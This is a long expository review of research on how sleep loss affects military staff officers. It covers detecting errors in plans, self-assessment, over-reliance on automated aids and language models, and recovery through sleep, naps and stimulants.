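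All these experiments concern people's own wrong actions, whereas an officer reviewing a plan is looking for someone else's mistakes. If the officer corrects the fuel total but types 21,060 instead of 21,600, he may feel the slip before he looks up, because he knew which keys he meant to press. When he reads the drafter's 12,600, the number doesn't conflict with anything he meant to do.

A tired officer who reads past a wrong total has also made a mistake, but it is a failure of perception. Vidal and colleagues separate such failures from errors of action and leave them out of their review. The size of the officer's error-related negativity (ERN) therefore can't predict how often he detects errors in somebody else's document. It is more relevant to the errors he introduces himself when he copies coordinates into the log or changes a figure in the draft.

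### Confidence in an answer

An officer checking his work can use his confidence to decide what to redo. Suppose he recomputes 30 totals and feels 95 percent sure of 20 of them and 60 percent sure of the other ten. If he is well calibrated, meaning that his confidence matches his accuracy, about one of the 20 and four of the ten will be wrong. By redoing only those ten, he could correct about four of his five mistakes. If he is overconfident and gets only 80 percent of the 20 right, he will send out four wrong totals that he saw no reason to redo.

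Since the 1990s, the Canadian defence laboratory that ran the 54-hour command-post experiment has studied how well sleep-deprived people's confidence matches their accuracy (calibration). Its researchers Baranski and Pigeau, joined at first by Angus, asked people after each answer how sure they were, or had them estimate their score before and after a whole task. The table gives Boardman and colleagues' summary of the results.

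| Year | People | Hours awake | Tasks | Self-assessment during sleep loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 men | 46 | Addition | Well calibrated, no change |
| 1997 | 41, including 2 women | 64 | Addition, perceptual comparison | Accurate on addition; accurate on comparison until 54 hours, then too high |
| 2002 | 5 men | 40 | Addition, perceptual comparison, reasoning, vigilance | No change on the first two; increasingly too low on reasoning and too high on vigilance |
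| 2007 | 64, including 25 women | 28 | Addition, perceptual comparison, general knowledge | Well calibrated on the first two, overconfident on general knowledge; no change |

People who had been awake for one or two nights got worse at mental arithmetic and knew roughly how much worse. They were overconfident about their general knowledge, but they had been just as overconfident when rested. The vigilance result is more worrying for a checker, because an officer who overestimates his vigilance has no reason to read the route paragraph twice. However, that result comes from only five men, in an experiment that also tested a drug.

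That drug was modafinil, which promotes wakefulness and which doctors use to treat narcolepsy. The laboratory had tested it earlier in a larger trial, reported in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995). In that trial, 41 military subjects worked 64 hours without sleep and received 300 milligrams of modafinil, 20 milligrams of the stimulant d-amphetamine or a placebo on three occasions.

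In *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep deprivation* (1997), which appears to use the same trial, Baranski and Pigeau compared subjects' estimates of their performance with their actual results. The placebo group's performance declined markedly and varied with the time of day, but sleep loss hardly affected how accurately they judged it. The amphetamine group also judged their performance accurately throughout. The modafinil group overestimated theirs, most of all two to four hours after a dose.

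The review's summary of this trial mentions overestimation on the comparison task after 54 hours but doesn't identify the group. The modafinil group may account for much of it, since the researchers found no substantial problem in the placebo group. With 41 people and three treatments, each group had only about 14 if the researchers divided them evenly.

Baranski and Pigeau acknowledged that modafinil was a safe and effective way to maintain performance, but they wanted to understand better how it affected people's judgement of themselves before anyone recommended it for fatigue. A person on modafinil may perform better than he would without it and still overestimate how well he is doing. An officer who took a dose at midnight would be most overconfident from 0200 to 0400, in the middle of the circadian low.

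Overconfidence may depend on dose and timing. Baranski (2004) notes that the 1997 subjects took a high dose when they had already lost sleep, to restore their performance. Other researchers have given 100 to 200 milligrams at a time, spread over the day, to keep performance from falling. The 1997 result does not show that people on that schedule also become overconfident.

Other laboratories that tested people without drugs have had less consistent results. Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 adults awake and gave them the PVT and an arithmetic task at three levels of difficulty. Sleep loss made people underestimate their scores more on the hardest arithmetic level, which involved repeatedly subtracting seven, but made their estimates more accurate on the PVT.

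Many other studies found a similar shift towards caution. In Boardman's 2021 review, sleep loss changed people's estimates of their own performance on 14 tasks, and on nine of them the estimates became more conservative. In the pooled data, however, people underestimated themselves somewhat less when they were short of sleep. This pooled result is a poor guide because the reviewers could not include the studies in which people had overestimated themselves, which did not report enough data.

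People may lower their estimates of their own performance after a night without sleep because they know that sleep loss impairs performance, so cautious estimates don't prove that they can see their own mistakes. An officer who says at 0400 that he has probably missed something could be right without knowing what he missed. His caution is a reason to get a second reader, who still wouldn't know where to look.

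Memory seems to be an exception to this caution. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *Sleep loss and temporal memory*, showed people two sets of photographs of faces and later asked which faces they had seen and in which set. After 35 hours awake, people recognised the faces as well as rested subjects did but were worse at remembering which set a face came from. According to the 2021 review, they were also more confident in their wrong answers. Caffeine improved their memory for the sets but did not restore it to the rested level. Mathew and colleagues also reported that people became more confident in their wrong answers on a visual memory task after repeated short nights.

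A staff officer often has to remember when he heard something. If a patrol reported a bridge intact on Monday night and destroyed on Tuesday, he may remember both reports clearly but be sure that the bridge was intact in the later one. His confidence would then be a worse guide to his accuracy than it is for the fuel sum. He could check the order in the log within seconds, but he would do so only if he doubted his memory.

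These studies also do not fully separate self-knowledge from rating habits and task difficulty. Some people give high confidence ratings however well they perform, and it is easier to tell right answers from wrong ones on an easy task. None of the studies in the 2021 review corrected for both effects. Participants also rated answers they had produced themselves. Nobody seems to have asked tired readers how sure they were that a page contained no errors, which is the judgement an officer makes when signing a plan.

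### Knowing that one is unfit to work

Commanders ask an officer whether he is all right to carry on, but rarely how sure he is of a particular calculation. He will probably answer based on how sleepy he feels, and after many short nights that feeling no longer reflects how well he is performing.

The best-known demonstration is *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003), a laboratory experiment with 48 healthy adults. One group spent 4 hours in bed every night for 14 days, another 6 hours and a third 8 hours. A fourth group went without sleep for three days. All of them took the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) and other tests during their waking hours and rated their sleepiness.

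In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, lapses on the PVT kept accumulating over the two weeks, faster in the 4-hour group. By the end, the deficits in both groups matched those seen after one or two nights without sleep. Sleepiness ratings rose over the first few days and then increased only slightly, even as lapses continued to accumulate. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

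According to Chmiel and Nadobnik, a key feature of chronic sleep restriction is that impairment can accumulate over days while sleepiness levels off or increases too little to reflect the decline. One plausible reason is that people compare how they feel today with how they felt yesterday. After ten short nights, an officer no longer clearly remembers feeling rested. He feels about the same as he did on the fifth day, so he concludes that he has got used to sleeping less.

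However, the gap between ratings and lapses may reflect how each is measured. A lapse count has a fixed unit and can keep rising, whereas a sleepiness scale has only a few steps, and people may change what they mean by each step over several days. If "fairly sleepy" comes to mean something worse, the ratings will stay level even though the person feels more tired. Ratings also depend on when they are taken. An officer who is asked over coffee may rate himself as more alert than he is at his desk, as the self-ratings in the Canadian command-post experiment suggest.

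Boardman and colleagues object to comparing sleepiness ratings with performance. They left studies of sleepiness ratings out of their review because they treat sleepiness and a person's assessment of his own performance as different things. The subjects in the 14-day experiment rated how sleepy they felt. If they had estimated their own lapses each day, they might have noticed some of the decline. The experiment therefore shows that feeling no sleepier is poor evidence of performing no worse, but it doesn't show that people had no insight into their performance.

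Studies that asked people to rate their own performance have given mixed results. The review found four, several of them on driving, in which people did this after a night of two to four hours' sleep. In all four, people rated themselves lower when they had slept less, but their ratings often did not match their individual scores. In one of these studies, by Smith and colleagues in 2016, the mismatch was largest in those who had slept least, while the people who performed worst rated themselves most accurately. The officer who misjudges himself most might therefore be one who is moderately impaired and still appears to cope.

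Averages also hide differences between people. Van Dongen (2004) found that some people are far more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, and that the same person tends to respond similarly each time. Neither baseline ability nor prior sleep explained the differences. These differences fell into three groups of measures: how sleepy, tired and low people felt; how well they processed information; and how well they sustained attention. A person's vulnerability on one group of measures was a poor guide to their vulnerability on the others.

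The officer who complains most of tiredness may be one of the better reviewers at 0400, while one who feels fine may be lapsing every few minutes. A chief of staff who picks a reviewer by asking who feels freshest could therefore choose the wrong officer. Officers differ consistently in how well they perform without sleep, so their performance on earlier sleepless nights would be a better guide, though few staffs are likely to have such records.

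### What an officer's word is worth

No experiment has compared officers' statements about their fitness for duty with the errors they then missed in a staff product, so any answer has to rest on other findings. The answer also depends on the kind of sleep loss the officer has had.

After one bad night, a staff officer's statement about his own fitness has some value, because people usually know they have slept badly and tend to judge their performance more cautiously. If he says he is not fit to review a plan, the chief of staff should believe him. If he says he is fit, he can probably still do the sums, and his doubts about particular totals are worth following up. His statement is weaker evidence that he will notice a wrong bridge name, because he may be unaware of his lapses. It is weaker still if he took modafinil a few hours earlier.

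When a staff officer has slept four to six hours a night for two weeks, his saying "I'm fine" is very weak evidence that he is. He would probably have said the same on the fourth day, when he was having fewer lapses of attention. People short of sleep also tend to overestimate their performance during the biological night, which is when staff make the final check of a plan due at dawn. The chief of staff would learn more by asking how many hours the officer has slept each night, since hours of sleep were a better guide to lapses than sleepiness ratings in the 14-day experiment.

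An officer who recognises his impairment may still carry on, out of pride or because nobody can replace him. Most of these experiments measured only what people knew about their performance. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Too tired to know* describes a Swedish project that also examines what people do to compensate, with two experiments planned for 182 and 300 people. In a headquarters, what an officer does would depend partly on whether someone else can review the plan if he admits at 0400 that he can't.

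## Whether tired people trust machines too much

A headquarters with no rested officer at 0400 may still have software that can help. A program can multiply the number of vehicles by the litres each needs, compare a convoy's route with a list of closed roads or propose a whole plan, and it works equally well at any hour. But when its answer is wrong, the outcome depends on whether a tired officer checks it.

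### Complacency and automation bias

Suppose the battalion's planning software marks the convoy's route as open because nobody has entered the patrol's report on the bridge. The report is in the log, where the officer could read it in a minute. If he approves the route because the software marks it as open, he makes a commission error: acting on a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. If the software only issues warnings, and he overlooks the bridge because no warning appeared, he makes an omission error.

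Both errors can result from automation bias, which means relying on a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. A related term, complacency, means checking an automatic process too little while supervising it because it usually works. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) connect the two in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In earlier experiments at their Berlin laboratory, between 21 and 75 percent of people followed an automated aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They generally had not checked every reading that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were especially likely to skip these checks.

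People can also make commission errors after completing a check. Some see evidence against the machine and discount it. Others look at the evidence without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". They did not test sleep loss, but a lapse in attention could easily have this effect. A tired officer could open the log, look over the bridge's coordinates without registering them, and close it believing he had checked them.

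### Saving effort or checking more

Tired people probably rely more on machines, because checking takes effort and they have less energy for it. In earlier experiments on supervising automatic systems, people who had lost a night's sleep switched to less demanding ways of gathering information. Tired shoppers also seem to take shortcuts. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, sleep-deprived people rated the quality of an unattractive refrigerator lower than rested people did, and were less likely to buy it. If tiredness also makes officers judge documents more by their appearance, they would read a neatly formatted plan less critically at 0400 than at noon.

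Tired people may instead check a machine's work more, because they know they are tired and expect to make mistakes. Some studies have also found that people take fewer risks after going without sleep for up to 36 hours, which could make them less willing to accept a diagnosis without checking it.

In Hockey's compensatory control model (1997), people under stress and fatigue rank their goals, consciously or not, and put extra effort into the most important one. As a result, they feel strained and do secondary tasks more slowly or less well. A supervisor who watches only the main task will therefore see little wrong.

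According to the model, tired people will keep checking a machine's work if they see checking as part of their main task, and drop it if they see it as an extra. The model alone therefore can't predict whether they will trust the machine too much. The artillery sergeants who stopped updating their targets for weather in 1977 had treated a useful but unrequested task as an extra.

### The Berlin experiment

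The Berlin laboratory tested the two predictions on 32 engineering students aged 19 to 32, who supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled conditions such as oxygen and pressure. Occasionally a part such as a valve broke and an alarm came on. The student had to identify the cause and send the right repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand.

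An automated aid gave a diagnosis with each alarm. Half of the students then planned and carried out the response themselves. For the other half, the aid carried out every step once they confirmed the diagnosis. All the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. As secondary tasks, they recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked as quickly as possible on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

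The students trained for four hours, passed a test on another day, and then worked two sessions a week apart. The day session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The night session ran from 4 to 8 a.m., when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

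The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults it assessed in the first session and the first 18 in the second. It then gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block. Because the order of sessions varied, 16 students encountered this failure during the day and 16 at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
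| Share of the necessary readings checked before the first repair order | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more, took longer to do so and made fewer commission errors. This surprised the researchers, who had expected sleepy people to save effort by checking less. The extra checks may explain the lower number of errors. In the daytime data, the seven students who followed the aid when it got a fault wrong had looked at an average of 61.5 percent of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught the mistake had looked at all of them. The seven had also become less thorough over the session, while the others stayed careful.

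Taking this care at night was harder for the students, who rated their effort higher and responded to the icon more slowly as the session went on, even while the aid was working. This fits Hockey's model, although performance on the other secondary task, recording carbon dioxide, was not significantly worse at night.

The more automated aid had another drawback. While students had it, they identified faults as quickly at night as by day. When they lost it for the last block, they had much more trouble working by hand at night than by day, but students who had used the simpler aid did not. A staff that relies on software for fuel planning through the night might have the same trouble if the network fails at 0500.

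The main result depends on a difference of six people. If sleep loss had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The students were also only mildly impaired. Their reactions on the PVT slowed by 16 milliseconds, a small change compared with the losses in the 54-hour command-post experiment. People who still have some effort in reserve can use it to check, and a staff on its third night may have less in reserve.

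The researchers also suggested that clicking through the readings may have helped the students stay awake, because watching a system that mostly runs itself is boring. If so, tired people would check more only when they have little else to do, and the finding might not apply to a busy officer in an operations centre during a battle.

### More checking, same mistakes

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a study for NASA by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, used the same simulation to try to separate the effect of the body clock from that of a sleepless night. NASA wants to know how astronauts will cope when automation fails on long missions. The 49 students came in at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and none had to stay up beforehand. The aid was right at first, then gave one wrong diagnosis, and was unavailable for a later fault.

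The early-morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more diagnostic steps when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis than when it was right. The afternoon group did not. This repeated the pattern from Berlin with different students, who had not stayed awake all night.

This time, however, the extra checking had no measurable benefit. When the aid was wrong, only 17 percent of repairs were correct, compared with 89 percent when it was right, and the early group did no better than the afternoon group. The failing system stayed outside its safe range for about 177 seconds on average, twice as long as when the aid was right, and this did not differ between the groups either.

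Training probably explains much of the contrast with Berlin. The Berlin students had practised for four hours and could diagnose more than 90 percent of faults correctly without help. The American students had spent 30 to 40 minutes on a slide presentation and five minutes practising, and they made only 66 percent of repairs correctly when the aid was missing. Checking a reading helps only if the person knows what it should show. An infantry officer who distrusts a fuel total, unlike a supply officer, may check every line and still not know which one is wrong.

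In a second simulation, the same students had to track a target while managing fuel, listening for radio messages and watching for warning lights. They did most of this as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. The exception was that they noticed fewer red lights at 5 a.m., 64 percent compared with 85 percent, and only when the tracking was difficult. The people who checked the life-support readings diligently had an alarm to tell them when to start. An officer using a planning program that fails silently has no alarm and must notice for himself that something needs checking.

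### Navy operators after 24 hours awake

The most relevant test of military personnel used a naval task that resembles reading a long document. Operators scroll through sonar images of the sea floor and look for rare threats among rocks, fish traps and wrecks. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel trained for this job. Software circled each object it classed as a target, and the operator accepted or rejected the circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates are secret, but they stayed the same throughout.

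Everyone worked four sessions of up to three hours, starting at 0700, 1800, 0030 and 0700 the next morning, without naps or caffeine. For comparison, they worked one of the two daytime sessions without the software. The table covers the sessions with the software.

| Session | Wrong circles accepted | Correct circles rejected | Targets found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, 0700 or 1800 | 26.8% | 21.7% | 79.0% | 103 |
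| 0030 | 21.2% | 17.4% | 80.5% | 84 |
| 0700 the next day | 23.1% | 19.4% | 78.3% | 73 |

As the operators got tired, the share of wrong circles they accepted fell slightly, but the statistical evidence favoured neither a real change nor the absence of one. They found as many targets as before and raised fewer false alarms. According to the summary of results, their trust in the software declined. Their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, mainly because they felt surer of their false alarms.

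Smith and colleagues conclude that performance with the software held up under fatigue. No tired operators worked without it, so the study can't show that the software was the reason. Rested operators, tested in the daytime, found about 79 percent of the targets with or without the software, so it had no visible benefit for them.

The tired sessions also always came last, when the operators had more practice, which could have hidden a decline. They had also seen the software circle many harmless objects by then, so their trust might have fallen just as much over four sessions spread across a week of good sleep. The operators finished 30 minutes sooner at the end than when rested, whereas the Berlin students slowed down at night. The operators may have sped up because of practice or because they wanted to go home.

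Even with these reservations, the naval study does not support the idea that a night without sleep makes people accept whatever a machine proposes. Its results are still not reassuring, because operators accepted more than a fifth of the wrong circles in every session, rested or not.

### Advice that nobody can check

One experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between pairs of European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours, and the others had slept normally. After each estimate, the students saw an adviser's guess and could revise their own.

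The researchers calculated how much weight each student gave the advice by dividing the distance he moved from his first estimate by the distance between that estimate and the advice. For example, if an officer thinks a battalion needs 20,000 litres, sees 12,600 in a draft and settles on 16,300, he has moved 3,700 litres out of a possible 7,400 and given the draft a weight of 50 percent.

The students knew how good their advisers were. One ranked 7th out of 100 people who had supposedly done the task before, and his estimates were off by 16 percent on average. The other ranked 52nd and was off by 55 percent.

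| Weight given to advice | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers together | 34% | 43% |
| Good adviser | 47% | 53% |
| Mediocre adviser | 22% | 34% |

Tired students relied more on advice than rested students did, but the increase was clear only for the mediocre adviser, whose estimates were no better than the tired students' own. Before seeing any advice, tired students' estimates were off by 52 percent and rested students' by 46 percent. The screen named the adviser each time, so tired students didn't confuse the two advisers. Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired students deliberately relied on others to make up for feeling less capable, but they did not measure the students' confidence.

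Relying on the good adviser helped the tired students, who started with slightly worse estimates than the rested students but ended with the same average error, 23 percent. The mediocre adviser improved the tired students' estimates by about 5 percentage points and the rested students' by about 8, a difference that could be due to chance. So it makes sense for a tired person to defer to an excellent source more than a rested person would.

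The advisers were people, and nobody has shown that tired students would treat a machine's estimates the same way. Another difference from the Berlin experiment may matter more. Students in Berlin who doubted the aid could open the readings and find out whether it was right, but the students who estimated distances had no map, so they could only decide how far to move towards the other person's number.

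This suggests that tired people may check a machine more carefully when they can check it and defer to it more when they can't, which would reconcile the results. No experiment has tested this by giving the same tired people both kinds of task, and the studies differ in many other ways, including the hours awake and the consequences of being wrong. If the explanation holds, a staff needs to know how much of a piece of software's output an officer can verify with what he has on his desk.

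### From a simulator to a staff plan

Most faults in the Berlin simulation took only two to four readings to check completely, which took seconds. An officer with the right inputs can redo the fuel total almost as quickly. The bridge is harder to check, because a patrol's report in the log can show that the route is impassable, but the absence of a report doesn't prove that the bridge is standing. For an estimate of what the enemy will do tomorrow, the officer may have nothing to check against, like the students without a map.

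Even when a complete check is possible, it can take too long. The night students spent three extra seconds on each fault, but verifying a 200-line plan at one minute per line would take more than three hours. An officer with one hour would have to choose which lines to trust without checking, and the Berlin experiment does not show how well tired people make that choice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The image contained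 all the evidence, but the radiologists had to rely on their own judgement to check the suggestion against it. The experiment did not test sleep loss.

The amount of work the machine has already done can also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Some had an aid that showed where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, both groups performed worse than pilots with no aid, often because they followed the aid despite what they could feel through the controls. The harm was greater when the aid recommended actions, and a finished plan is closer to that kind of aid than to a bare warning. However, the Berlin experiment found no such difference between its two aids, so the effect does not appear in every task.

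The researchers in Berlin had also warned the students to check the aid's diagnoses, no more than about a week before it failed. Officers get such warnings in training, perhaps months before a night when the software fails, and by then it may have been right hundreds of times. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, after 36 correct ones. The experiment did not test how people respond to a tenth failure, or to a program whose small mistakes nobody notices.

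One night awake also does not represent two weeks of short nights, when people feel less impaired than they are. If tired people check more because they feel tired, they should check less as they get used to the feeling. The nearest study of restricted sleep does not test this. In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) had eight people steer two small satellites around simulated debris, once after three nights of 9 hours in bed and once after three nights of 3.5 to 4.5 hours. In half of the trials, the display also showed projected positions and collision warnings.

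The task was so hard that about 93 percent of trials ended in a collision or some other failure. The order of the two sessions mattered more than how much people had slept before each one. People who were rested in their first session survived for about 56 seconds in their second, when they were short of sleep, while people who started short of sleep survived for only 43 seconds in their second, when they were rested. The improved display helped people judge the satellites' direction only if they had been rested in the first session. Schneider and colleagues infer that people need sleep to learn a new system well. With eight subjects this is only a hint, but it is a reason to teach officers new planning software before an operation rather than during one. The information added to the display was never wrong, so the study can't show whether short sleep makes people too trusting.

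There is even less evidence for software based on language models. Searches of the research databases PubMed and arXiv found no experiment on whether sleep loss or fatigue changes how much people rely on language models. Studies that do not involve fatigue show that people can rely on them too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnoses showed automation bias even when the language model they used was wrong.

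Language models also present answers differently from the Berlin aid, which named a fault in a few words. A model can surround a wrong answer with fluent, assured prose, which may convey more confidence than is warranted. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. A tired reader might be more easily persuaded by such prose, or might find a long explanation too tiring to read and go straight to the total.

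A model's answer may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six questions about films, and some could consult a language model. Those who could were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. For an officer at 0400 with no recent report on a bridge, "I don't know" is the correct answer, and it would lead him to send someone to look. If he has already read a model's answer that the route is open, he may sign the plan instead.

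## What sleep, naps, shifts and stimulants restore

A tired staff can sleep longer, nap, divide the night into shifts, or take caffeine or stronger stimulants. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these helps an officer find errors in a plan, but some experiments measured recovery on tasks that resemble parts of checking, such as spotting a target that appears without warning, converting a code, or reasoning from fixed rules. Sleep restored most of what people had lost on these tasks, except in the first minutes after waking, when a staff may want an officer to sign a plan.

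### Four hours a night

*The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations* (Haslam, 1981) describes two British field trials called Early Call. In the first, 68 men of the Parachute Regiment dug, patrolled and stood sentry on a cold, wet moor in northern England for nine days. They formed three platoons, each scheduled for a different amount of sleep every 24 hours. For comparison, all the men slept 6 hours a night for two days beforehand and three days afterwards. A hundred military observers, most working in shifts, watched them around the clock.

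| Scheduled sleep per 24 hours | Men who lasted nine days | How long observers found physical work acceptable | Pop-up targets hit on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None; all had left after four nights | 3 days | None left to test |
| 1.5 hours | 48% | 6 days | 28% |
| 3 hours | 91% | 9 days | 37% |

Lack of sleep was only one reason the first platoon left. It rained heavily on the fourth day, the platoon commander had already withdrawn, and the men calculated that they had just passed 100 hours awake, which they saw as a landmark. But the observers thought the platoon had stopped being effective by the third day.

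The trial shows that a little sleep keeps soldiers in the field, but not that it keeps them thinking well. Scores on most of the paper tests, which included decoding, map plotting and logical reasoning, fell fast over the first four days and were about equally bad in all three platoons. The 1.5-hour platoon tended to score higher than the 3-hour one, which Haslam attributed to its strong motivation. The testing times may also have hidden a benefit of sleep, because the sleepless platoon took the tests at 0200, while the other two took them at 0400 and 0530, only 30 minutes after waking.

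Belenky and colleagues wrote in their 1987 review that the 3-hour platoon remained militarily effective for all nine days. Haslam's own conclusion was narrower, because the observers judged physical tasks. By the ninth day, the platoon was missing almost two thirds of the targets in a test that combined shooting with vigilance. A chief of staff who read only the review could conclude that 3 hours of sleep is enough for his planners, which the trial doesn't support.

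Early Call II tested recovery more directly. Ten trained infantrymen went 90 hours without scheduled sleep in a winter exercise, and brain recordings showed that they dozed for only about an hour. They then slept from 0145 to 0545 on each of the next six nights. They took decoding and logical reasoning tests at 1300, at 0100 and just after waking at 0545. The table shows approximate scores as a percentage of the men's scores before and after the exercise.

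| Stage of the trial | Decoding | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Third day without sleep | 50 | 35 |
| After the first 4 hours of sleep | 80 | 60 |
| Days 7 to 9, at 1300 and 0100 | 90 | 83 |
| Days 4 to 9, on waking at 0545 | 66 | 35 |

Decoding recovered faster and further than reasoning. It is the more mechanical of the two tests, and so the closer to recomputing a fuel total. Noticing also recovered, as measured by the shooting test, in which targets appeared at unpredictable times. The men hit 68 percent of targets when rested, did 20 percent worse without sleep, and returned to their rested level after three nights with 4 hours of sleep each.

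Neither paper test required the men to replace old information with new, as an officer must when a patrol reports that a bridge he has been relying on is gone. The trial therefore can't show whether this kind of judgement recovers at the same rate.

The results probably overstate the benefit of 4 hours of sleep. The comparison scores came from days when the men slept 6 hours a night and may already have been short of sleep, so a full recovery meant only a return to that level. They also spent three hours every evening in a warm, dry building, which Haslam thought might explain why they reasoned better at 0100 than at 1300. Six nights are too few to show what happens over weeks, and in the 14-day experiment described earlier, people with 4 hours in bed kept accumulating lapses. The study had only ten men, and no group continued without sleep, so practice may also account for part of the improvement.

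After the exercise, the men slept for an average of 19.5 hours during a 30-hour rest period and showed no remaining loss of performance. The American drivers who had spent 3 hours a night in bed for a week were still lapsing more than usual after three nights of 8 hours. One very long sleep may therefore restore more than several ordinary nights, although the two studies used different tests.

### Woken to approve a plan

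The poor scores at 0545 are partly due to sleep inertia, the grogginess that slows thinking and reactions just after waking. Most of the men in Early Call II could not start the reasoning test within five minutes of waking. Haslam attributed only about 5 to 10 percent of the loss to the hour of day and another part to waking itself. Her soldiers had no threat to rouse them, and she noted that a real emergency might wake people faster.

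Sleep inertia also affects simple calculation. *The Impact of Task Length on Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) Performance* (Caldwell, Ramspott and Gardner, 1998) cites work by Wilkinson and Stretton in which reaction time, arithmetic and coordination were particularly poor within 15 minutes of waking. Inertia usually lasts 15 to 30 minutes after normal sleep and is more severe after sleep loss. In some experiments, people woken from recovery sleep did worse than people who had not been allowed to sleep.

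Suppose a captain wakes the executive officer at 0400 to approve the resupply plan, because the convoy leaves at 0500. The executive officer can hold a conversation and sign his name, but having just woken, he will struggle to work out 60 × 120 × 3 or remember what a patrol said before he went to bed. If he signs and goes back to sleep, everyone else will assume that a rested officer has checked the plan. The captain could avoid this by waking him at 0315 and giving him the plan at 0400. Even 45 minutes may not be long enough for a very tired man, since the soldiers in the first Early Call trial still did poorly half an hour after waking.

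Gillberg compared one-hour naps at 2100 and 0430 in people who were short of sleep and found that both helped, but the later nap restored more. But naps in the circadian low also cause the worst sleep inertia, and Dinges and his colleagues found that people who nap early, before they have lost much sleep, keep up their performance better than those who nap late. An officer who has to check a plan at 0400 should therefore nap in the evening if he can, while one who will not be needed before 0700 could sleep through the circadian low.

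Officers may also underrate naps because of how they feel on waking. In an experiment at Caldwell's laboratory, people who had napped were in a worse mood on waking than people who had stayed up all night, but later their mood, alertness and performance were better. Army Times' *Pushups, run, plank and tactical nap* (2022) describes the army's "tactical nap" of about 20 minutes, which commanders should encourage when a full night's sleep is impossible.

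### Sleep in the operations centre

Sleep restores little if something keeps interrupting it. In their chapter on continuous combat, Belenky and colleagues describe an experiment by Bonnet (1987) in which a tone sounded every two to three minutes and grew louder until the sleeper responded. One group had to wake fully, move and speak. Another only had to shift position. For a third group, the tone stopped as soon as the brain recording changed, so they neither moved nor spoke. All three groups got nearly the normal total amount of sleep, but it did not restore their alertness or performance the next day.

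Walter Reed researchers used this result to explain a complaint they often heard from army commanders, who had taken their advice and slept for four hours but woken up feeling no better. When asked, the commanders typically said they had slept in a corner of the operations centre. The researchers suggested that voices and radio static had repeatedly disturbed the commanders' brains without waking them, as the tones did to Bonnet's third group.

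This is a hypothesis, because nobody recorded the commanders' brain activity. They could also have felt no better on waking because of sleep inertia, or because they had lost too much sleep for four hours to make up. The commanders described only how they felt, and Caldwell's experiment shows that this can differ from how well people work. Still, moving a camp bed away from the radios takes very little effort, and it would help if the hypothesis is right.

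Sleeping in several pieces is much less harmful than waking every few minutes. In later British work reported in the 1987 review, four separate hours of sleep were as restorative as four hours in one block. An officer who has to get up once an hour may therefore lose less than one who can stay in bed but is woken every few minutes by a loudspeaker. But the officer who gets up every hour will have sleep inertia after each nap, so he should not check anything important as soon as he gets up.

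The same British research found that after three days without sleep, soldiers performed substantially better when they merely expected a two-hour nap. Expecting a nap cannot have reduced their need for sleep, so motivation must have produced the improvement. This result suggests that an officer could look recovered on a short test before he has slept at all.

### Sleeping before the operation

A staff that knows when an operation will start can sleep more in advance. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research calls this sleep banking and dates its discovery to a study it published in 2009. People who had slept longer than usual lost alertness and performance more slowly when they later went short of sleep. The benefit appears only during later sleep loss, which may be why researchers had thought extra sleep was of little use.

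*Sleep Dispatch*, a Walter Reed Army Institute of Research guide for soldiers, recommends banking sleep before night or sustained operations by going to bed earlier or getting up later, and states that every extra hour in the preceding two weeks can help. It presents banking sleep as a way to preserve military effectiveness in general and does not report its effect on calculation or on judging new information.

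Banking sleep is also harder for a staff than for the units it directs. Officers write the plans in the two weeks before an operation, so those who most need extra sleep have little time for it. In an unexpected crisis, a staff has no chance to bank sleep beforehand.

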